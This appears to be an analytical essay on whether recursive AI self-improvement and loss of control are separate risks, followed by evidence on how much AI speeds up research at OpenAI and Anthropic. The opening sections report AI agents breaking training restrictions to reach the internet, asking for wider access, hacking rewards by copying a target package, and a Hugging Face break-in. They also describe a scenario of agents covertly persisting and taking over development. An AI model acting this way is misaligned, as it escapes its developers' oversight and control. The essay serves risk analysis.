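On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training had to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, it tested the connection by asking about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to get wider access to the web.

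This time OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The agent hadn't broken into any outside system, so there was little to recover. OpenAI closed the gap and abandoned training that model. The incident was a mild deviation, but it came two months after a much worse failure had put the company on its guard. OpenAI's training was also already penalising this behaviour correctly, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent it.

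OpenAI later searched the remaining services its models might use to reach the internet. Its agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that by late October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of those cases were presumably small. In July OpenAI had said it knew of nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

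### What part self-improvement played

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that recursive self-improvement caused either incident. People at OpenAI decided to build the research model, chose what its training should encourage and launched the tests. OpenAI traces much of the July behaviour to that training. During one run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to touch, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that had to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. None of the accounts describes an agent designing a successor or deliberately changing a model's weights.

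The evidence on this point comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR's investigators could read the agents' reasoning during the attack, but their work did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The accounts also leave out how much of the research model's code other AI agents had written. Given how OpenAI works, it may have been a lot. If so, the model would be a product of assisted research, with people still making the decisions.

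Something close to self-evolution did play a part. The message board worked as a shared memory, where notes and tools outlasted the agents that had made them. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. The agents became more capable as they worked, although the underlying model stayed the same. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access were available, so what the agents did then helped to shape the model that later attacked Hugging Face. Neither people nor AI had planned this feedback.

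Control can therefore fail without recursive self-improvement, at least to the degree of a deviation. This is good evidence that loss of control is not merely the last stage of self-improvement. It is much weaker evidence about bounded or strict losses, which might require AI far more capable than the July models. Self-improvement is one way such AI could arise.

Loss of control could also come first, followed by self-improvement that people don't direct. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes such a scenario in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), which gives her personal view. She imagines agents that secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, recruit newer and more capable models, and eventually control the development of future systems. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months of the incident, though she notes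 that the July agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people.

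## When two risks count as separate

Control failed at OpenAI in July without recursive self-improvement, but that alone doesn't make the two dangers separate risks, partly because the word "risk" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical ones. "Risk" can mean an unwanted event, as when someone calls lung cancer a major risk for smokers, or the cause of one, as when someone calls smoking a major health risk. It can also mean the probability of the event, or that probability multiplied by a measure of severity. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that writers on AI also use the word for both causes and outcomes. A list that includes both self-improvement and loss of control may therefore contain a cause and its outcome, like a list that includes both smoking and lung cancer.

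### Source, pathway, event and harm

Safety engineers avoid this ambiguity by naming each part of a risk pathway. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which adopts ISO's general risk management vocabulary, adds the term "risk source" for anything that could give rise to risk, alone or in combination. An event, defined as an occurrence or a change of circumstances, can be the source of a further risk.

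Suppose a model builds a successor with unchecked aims, and the successor then resists shutdown. The first model's ability to do AI research is a risk source. Building the successor is both an event and the source of what follows. Once the successor resists, people have lost control, but nobody has been harmed yet. Harm occurs if the successor then disables a power grid and hospital patients die.

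Company safety frameworks mostly deal with the start of this chain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that many of them focus on what models can do, including "AI self-improvement", and pay less attention to how and where people use the models. Loss of control comes later in the chain, though writers place it differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives a hazard, an event and a consequence for each of six dangers. In "sudden loss of control", the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it makes bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin doesn't list self-improvement separately because the definition of sudden loss of control includes it as a way for an AI to become superintelligent quickly. In "gradual loss of control", AI displaces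 human labour and people lose their autonomy, so the loss is itself the consequence.

Under the ISO/IEC definition, losing autonomy isn't a harm, since it need not damage anyone's health or property. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation as one of three existential outcomes, even if people survive and prosper. It seems reasonable to treat a temporary loss of control as a dangerous state and a permanent one as a harm in itself.

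### Five tests

Once the parts of the pathway have separate names, five more specific questions can replace "is it a distinct risk?"

1. Occurrence: can each happen without the other?
2. Harm: does each end in a harm that the other does not?
3. Measurement: can people measure each one separately?
4. Safeguards: does each need protections of its own?
5. Decision: does listing them separately change what anyone does?

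The occurrence test is the easiest to apply, because it needs only one plausible case for each combination.

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs its own successors | In a sealed data centre, a model designs its successor, which designs another. People test each one, and the series stops when they order a halt. | A model designs a successor whose aims nobody has checked. The successor copies itself to outside computers, and people can't shut it down. |
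| People design the models | Engineers use an AI assistant to write a new model's code. They choose the design and can switch off both systems. | An agent that people designed copies itself to rented servers in several countries, and its operator can't find all the copies. |

So far, only the bottom row has real examples, with ordinary assisted research on the left and the July break-in, a mild case, on the right. Chin also offers a historical analogy for losing control without a sudden leap in AI ability. On 6 May 2010, one large sell order and the reactions of automated trading programs wiped almost $1 trillion off American share prices, which recovered within half an hour. The crash took minutes, but it came after a move to automated trading that had taken years.

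The top-left case is hypothetical, and whether it is possible depends partly on what it means to "direct" an AI system. If directing includes making the design decisions, strict self-improvement always involves some loss of control and the cell is empty. The example uses a looser sense, in which people set the system's goal and limits and can enforce them, much as a client directs an architect. It also assumes that they understand their test results. Under these assumptions, self-improvement passes the test for a separate risk. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly conclude that recursive improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe. Their analysis is conceptual, so it supports a claim about what is possible rather than what is likely.

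Two risks can pass the occurrence test even when one causes the other. Smoking and lung cancer, for example, would fill all four cells of a similar table. About a quarter of lung cancer cases worldwide are in people who have never smoked, according to *Lung cancer in never-smoking females*, and many smokers never get the disease. Smoking is still a cause, because smokers get lung cancer far more often than they would if they didn't smoke. A table of possible cases can't show that difference.

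### Harms, measurements, safeguards and decisions

The result of the harm test depends on how finely someone describes the harm. Most AI dangers could end in mass death, so described that broadly they would all be one risk, but with enough detail any two would differ. A more useful version of the test is whether one danger could still do serious damage if people had completely prevented the other. Smoking passes because it would still cause heart disease if lung cancer were prevented. Self-improvement passes if it can do grave damage while people stay in charge, for instance by giving one company overwhelming power.

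*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proposes several quantities that could distinguish self-amplifying research from progress with other causes, including how strongly better AI speeds up research, how well improvements carry over into the next model, and how long each development cycle lasts. None of these measures control, since a laboratory could score highly on all of them and still be able to shut its AI off reliably. Measuring control requires other quantities, such as how long staff take to stop a misbehaving agent, which was about two and a half hours at OpenAI in September.

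Such measurements may still miss what people are afraid of. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One researcher, quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), thought that the more concrete a red line for automated research became, the less it had to do with the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion. Ziosi and colleagues have the broader concern that a test of ability does not measure risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies have no comparable figure for either danger. So self-improvement and loss of control do fairly well on this test only in the sense that people can measure conditions that contribute to each.

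The two dangers also seem to need some different safeguards. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists possible restrictions on self-improvement, including monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels. A monthly limit wouldn't contain an agent that had already escaped, and shutting down that agent wouldn't slow the research. But the same list includes keeping meaningful human control, so the safeguards overlap.

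Loss of control might split into two risks under this test, one sudden and one gradual. To prevent the sudden kind, Chin mainly recommends halting development in time, for example when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Halting development would hardly work against the gradual kind, because that risk comes from generally capable AI, which most people want. Chin instead suggests managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their economic needs.

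Separate rules for two dangers can fail together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all. A company could likewise write one rule for self-improvement and another for loss of control, then enforce both with the same monitoring tool. The July agents could read the credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

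The decision test is the most practical of the five. *Comprehension Audits* points out that rules triggered by a model's public release don't cover automated AI research, which a developer can do with models it never releases. A separate entry for self-improvement might lead a regulator to require checks before internal deployment. It would also give the danger a "risk owner", ISO's term for whoever has the accountability and authority to manage a risk. But the regulator could get the same checks by extending its rules on loss of control to unreleased models, in which case the extra entry would change very little.

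Companies' criteria for listing a danger don't establish whether two dangers are separate, because two entries can both meet the criteria and still describe the same chain of events. The criteria of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, are much like OpenAI's five conditions, apart from the one about measurability.

Smoking passes all five tests for counting as a separate risk from lung cancer. Doctors can count cigarettes and tumours separately, a tobacco tax is no substitute for surgery, and governments sensibly run anti-smoking campaigns and cancer wards as different programmes. Smoking still causes lung cancer. Self-improvement could likewise deserve its own entry and also be a major cause of loss of control.

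### Risk multipliers

A risk multiplier raises the likelihood or severity of other risks without being a separate harm. The closest term in the ISO vocabulary is "risk driver", a factor with a major influence on risk. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential risk factor" in much the same way. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explains that such a factor may not itself be an existential risk, but it makes a catastrophe more likely or people less able to respond.

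In 18 of the interviews Field and colleagues held with AI researchers, participants described automated AI research as amplifying all the other risks from AI. "It just speeds up other threat models," one said. Sienicki and Sienicki call recursive improvement a possible "risk amplifier", but add that it could also produce better safety tests and defences, so it could either raise or lower risk overall.

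If self-improvement doubled the chance of a biological attack from 1% to 2%, a careful analyst would raise the estimate for biological attacks. Adding another percentage point under self-improvement would count the increase twice. A factor that only multiplies other risks therefore adds no separate amount to the total, though it may be the best place to intervene because it affects so many risks at once. Self-improvement could multiply some risks and directly cause others.

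### Counting a catastrophe twice

An example with invented numbers shows how much the overlap can matter. Suppose the probability of recursive self-improvement is 0.4. If it happens, there is a 0.20 chance of a catastrophe through loss of control and a 0.05 chance of one by some other route, and the two can't both occur. If it doesn't happen, the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control is 0.05. The example leaves out catastrophes that involve neither self-improvement nor loss of control.

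| What happens | Calculation | Probability | Entry it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, then catastrophe through loss of control | 0.4 × 0.20 | 0.08 | Both |
| Self-improvement, then catastrophe by another route | 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.02 | Self-improvement only |
| No self-improvement, but catastrophe through loss of control | 0.6 × 0.05 | 0.03 | Loss of control only |
| Any of these | | 0.13 | |

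A risk register, an organisation's list of the risks it has identified, would show 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 for self-improvement and 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11 for loss of control. Both figures are correct, but adding them gives 0.21 because this counts the 0.08 in the top row twice. Subtracting the overlap once gives the true total: 0.10 + 0.11 − 0.08 = 0.13.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can add expected losses even when the risks depend on each other. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the losses under two entries, the expected value of *L*₁ + *L*₂ is always the sum of their separate expected values. But each loss must appear under only one entry. The top row is mistaken because it breaks this condition, not because one danger makes the other more likely.

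Merging the entries can cause the opposite error, an undercount. If the company deletes self-improvement from its register as a mere cause of loss of control, the register shows 0.11 and omits the 0.02 in the second row. The omitted 0.02 is about 15% of the total risk, and improving off switches would not reduce it. The company could keep it by renaming the merged entry "self-improvement or loss of control", but its staff would have to remember that the entry covers catastrophes in which nobody loses control. If the other route is a biological attack that the register already lists, the 0.02 belongs under that entry, and listing it under self-improvement as well would count it twice.

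Overlapping figures can still help people decide what to prevent. If stopping self-improvement left the 0.05 chance of catastrophe that the example assigns to a world without it, the total would fall from 0.13 to 0.05, a reduction of 62%. Preventing every catastrophe through loss of control would leave 0.02, a reduction of 85%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, as is common in public health. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives the example of cardiovascular disease that results from smoking, inactivity and poor diet together. Such a case counts towards all three causes, and health services have several ways to prevent it. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* instead divides cases among combinations of causes, so that the shares add up to exactly 100%. The three rows of the table similarly divide the total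 into 62%, 15% and 23%.

Nobody knows the real probabilities. Conitzer argues that people don't even have clear frameworks yet for thinking about the likely outcomes of self-improvement, so a company that put precise probabilities in its risk register would mostly be recording guesses.

### Why biological and cyber risks stay separate

Biological and cyber risks overlap too. An attacker could hack a laboratory to steal the design of a pathogen, or disable hospital computers during an epidemic, and Chin notes that a field called cyberbiosecurity studies such cases. The two risks also match on six of the seven characteristics Chin uses to compare dangers, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether one agent or many cause it. The only difference in Chin's scheme is that people carry out biological attacks, whereas an AI might carry out a cyberattack by itself.

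Lists of risks still separate cyberattacks from biological attacks because neither is the main route to the other. Most cyberattacks have nothing to do with pathogens, and a biological attack doesn't require hacking. Protecting against one also leaves much of the other risk in place, since a software update won't stop an epidemic. Because the two risks do overlap, the teams working on them need to cooperate to some extent and take care when adding the risks together.

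In the invented example, by contrast, four-fifths of the catastrophes under self-improvement also involve loss of control. That share depends heavily on the assumption that self-improvement raises the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control from 0.05 to 0.20. If the chance stayed at 0.05, the entries for self-improvement and loss of control would be 0.04 and 0.05, with an overlap of 0.02. Half the risk under self-improvement would then not involve loss of control, and the case for treating self-improvement as a separate threat would be much stronger.

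## How much AI now speeds up AI research

People can measure how much AI already helps with AI research, though not the probability of recursive self-improvement. Developers published many measurements of this help in 2026, and they vary widely. Agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Engineers at Anthropic merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024, and staff there who use its strongest model think they are about 12 times as productive. But an outside review of Anthropic found that its models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

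These figures could all be right, because they measure different things: how much researchers use AI, how much they produce, how often AI succeeds at research tasks, and how fast the resulting models improve. Only the last comes close to measuring a research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. Researchers could use AI widely and produce twice as much without AI research advancing any faster.

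### How much researchers use AI

Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. According to OpenAI, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

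An agent-workday measures running time. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress adds a full day to the total, while one that finishes a week's work in ten minutes adds almost nothing. The ratio shows that agents have become part of the daily routine at OpenAI, but it could overstate or understate how much work they do.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI itself judged that it had met the intern goal, and its data suggest that the intern needs a fair amount of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

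Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, introduced an index meant to measure how much of the work AI does, rather than how long it runs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person.

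Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Claude "leads" work at level 4 in a weaker sense than usual, because a person gives it the task, whereas someone who leads a research project has usually had a say in what the project is about. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still a large change in how Anthropic works. The exact percentage is less trustworthy, because Anthropic estimated it from Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The index also can't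 be used to calculate a speed-up, because it leaves out how long each task took and how long a person would have needed.

### More code and more experiments

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed about the same from 2021 through 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree.

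Even when AI writes good code, the amount it writes can overstate how much it speeds up research, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would have done without Claude, so it didn't save four years of anyone's time. The fixes were useful, but they are weak evidence of how much sooner the next model will arrive.

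Such a large rise in code may not set even a minimum for the speed-up. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view with which some colleagues disagree, has worked through what it would imply. Suppose every useful change needs coding and other work, such as deciding what to build, in a fixed ratio, and the other work used to take half of an engineer's day. Even instantaneous coding could then only double the output of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. Output could rise eightfold only if the other work had originally taken an eighth of the day or less. So either engineers have also become much faster at the rest of their job, or they now write more code for each decision. A reader who replied to Kwa described the latter, saying that AI lets people test more product ideas but that they find good ones about as often as before.

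Experiments are a better measure of research than lines of code. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, and more chips allow more experiments whether or not AI helps run them.

OpenAI also has less formal evidence that AI saves researchers time. Several of its teams have held office hours where colleagues could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help have declined too.

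### How often AI succeeds at research tasks

On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's engineers gave it, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. If the judge overrates Claude now, it probably did so six months ago too, so the increase is more believable than the 76% figure itself. The increase also depends on which tasks engineers choose to give Claude. It understates Claude's progress if they hand over harder problems as Claude improves, and overstates it if they have learned which problems to keep for themselves.

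In one test, scored by measured speed rather than by a judge, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

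Claude is evidently far better than people at this kind of task, but Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold gain in this test as a real training speed-up. The gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains a frontier model.

A third test covers choosing what to do next in research, which people still do better. Anthropic found 129 moments in sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, beat it 64%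 of the time.

The test is easier to win than it sounds because it uses only moments when the researcher chose badly. Anthropic ran it again on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, partly to check whether the judge preferred answers from AI, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So Claude often improves on a poor decision but seldom on a good one. That would make it useful to researchers, but it doesn't yet show that Claude could direct a research project.

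Outsiders' benchmarks show equally fast progress, at least where the tasks are well defined. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real codebase and bug report and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored near the maximum 15 months later. Inventing something new is harder for models, as Owen and Bye's test of new training techniques showed.

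METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model can complete half the time. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's November tests of public models and finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

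AI research didn't become 180 times faster between 2024 and 2026, even though time horizons grew by that factor, from four minutes to 12 hours. Someone has to check which tasks a model got right if it succeeds only half the time, and a laboratory's work includes many things that METR's tasks leave out. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to base its predictions about automated coding on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explains why the group wanted a better measure. The group was trying to predict when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and it was unclear which time horizon, if any, would correspond to that point.

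Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. With each doubling, an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. This is closer to what they want to know, but it requires a reliable figure for how much faster engineers are today, which is surprisingly hard to get.

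### How much faster people think they are

The best-known attempt to measure how much AI speeds up work found that it made people slower. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. Each listed real tasks that needed doing, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most chose the coding tool Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. Outside experts had forecast that the tasks would take 38–39% less time with AI, according to METR's summary on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel.

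The slowdown result is out of date because the models tested are now several generations old. A follow-up study couldn't establish how much had changed. Developers had come to expect more from AI, and they often left out the tasks on which they expected the most help, presumably because they might have been randomly assigned to do them without it. The follow-up also paid $50 an hour rather than $150, which may have put some people off. Its estimate of AI's benefit is probably a lower bound.

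Much of the evidence from inside companies consists of staff's own estimates, which may differ from measured gains. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent thought Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about developers' estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, about double their estimate a few months earlier.

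Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regards the October answers as very weak evidence. People answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size, framing and questions. The October answers do suggest that something changed a great deal during 2026, since the same kind of person, with the same tendency to exaggerate, now reports a much larger benefit, but we can't determine the size of that benefit from them.

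### Why large gains on tasks give smaller gains overall

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 hours of the work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project now takes 28 hours. Overall, it is only about 3.6 times faster (100 ÷ 28). In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

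| Share of work that AI speeds up | How many times faster that share becomes | Hours left of the original 100 | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 10 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 100 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 12 | 54.2 | 1.8 |

Once AI is fast, making it faster adds little to the overall speed-up. Going from 10 times to 100 times faster on the same 80% of the work raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. It could never exceed 5, because the other 20 hours of work would remain even if the AI took no time at all. Extending AI's help to another 10% of the work does more. The bottom row suggests how a twelvefold gain for individuals might be compatible with a doubling for the company. If staff were 12 times faster at only half of the work needed to produce a better model, the whole would go 1.8 times faster.

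As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, reviewing it became the new bottleneck. Claude's automated reviews help, and a retrospective analysis found that they would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public website. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time. Experiments also need computing power, however quickly they are written, and OpenAI thinks this may become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

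The formula is only a guide because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they can do more of whatever has become easier. A team might run ten rough experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. This would make the overall gain larger than the formula predicts, though a team short of chips might not have that choice. Measuring how much faster the whole process has become requires looking at the models it produces.

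### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusual access to the company. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The data included test scores for three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October.

The main measure was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score. The scores of Anthropic's models began rising faster in about October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's estimate that they have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between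 March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

This is a comparison with the past, whereas a research speed-up is a comparison with what would be happening now without AI. To estimate the speed-up, METR had to consider what else might have changed. It is confident that training compute did not begin to grow faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises the argument that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively concludes that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

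The timing fits that conclusion reasonably well. Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026, four months after the line on the plot became steeper. It may already have been helping a lot in smaller ways, but it would be strange if AI had caused most of the acceleration from the start.

In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures for the doubled pace and AI's 80% share of the acceleration to estimate that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. The exact result depends on how the 80% share is interpreted. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, the speed-up is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8. If the causes of the acceleration multiply one another, it is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's figures.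 Because the estimate relies on those figures, it doesn't independently confirm them.

Anthropic had published lower estimates of its own in system cards, the technical documents that come with its models.

| Estimate for Anthropic | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | thezvi |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Infobae |
| METR, from Anthropic's index | 1.9 | thezvi |
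| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 | Lorica |
| AI Futures Project, the part due to AI | 1.7 | Lifland and colleagues |

METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku system card because it includes the newer unreleased models. The range in the middle of the table comes from Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and is a good reason not to take 1.9 too literally. In one analysis of the same benchmarks the acceleration almost disappears, while in another the pace nearly triples.

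The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at these than at messier work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out any benefit that some researchers were already getting from AI in 2024 and 2025, though the 2025 trial suggests this benefit was small.

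Outsiders can't check the result. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that argument untenable. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. In the same reply, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research and added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

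METR's involvement partly answers the complaint that developers set and grade their own measures, though the index and the data were still Anthropic's. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had reasons to prefer both a high and a low estimate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but its safety rules require more of it once AI speeds up its research enough. Any bias seems to have been towards a low estimate. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it considers it plausible that the company's July models had already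 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What the figures support together

AI is very probably speeding up Anthropic's research, by a factor of about 1.7 on work with measurable results. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's low and high figures for the change in pace, 1.3 and 3, correspond to speed-ups of roughly 1.2 and 2.5. Uncertainty about the share widens the range further. The counts of agents, code and successful tasks can't narrow it, but they all rose steeply in the same months, which makes it easier to believe that AI is responsible.

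The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to thezvi.

There is no comparable estimate for the whole industry. OpenAI's September account measures use, output and task success, and the company warns that progress probably won't rise as fast as those measures. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's review is a large improvement, but it covers only one company, which invited the reviewers in.

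Staff told METR that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, so it is not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. METR does see some signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more. A large speed-up has therefore come before AI designs its own successors, and any danger from speed alone could also arrive before then. If models improve twice as fast, their testers have half as long to prepare for a given level of ability, even if people can still switch every model off.

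Faster research could also help those people, depending on its subject. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% for the research that AI itself drove. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and says that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

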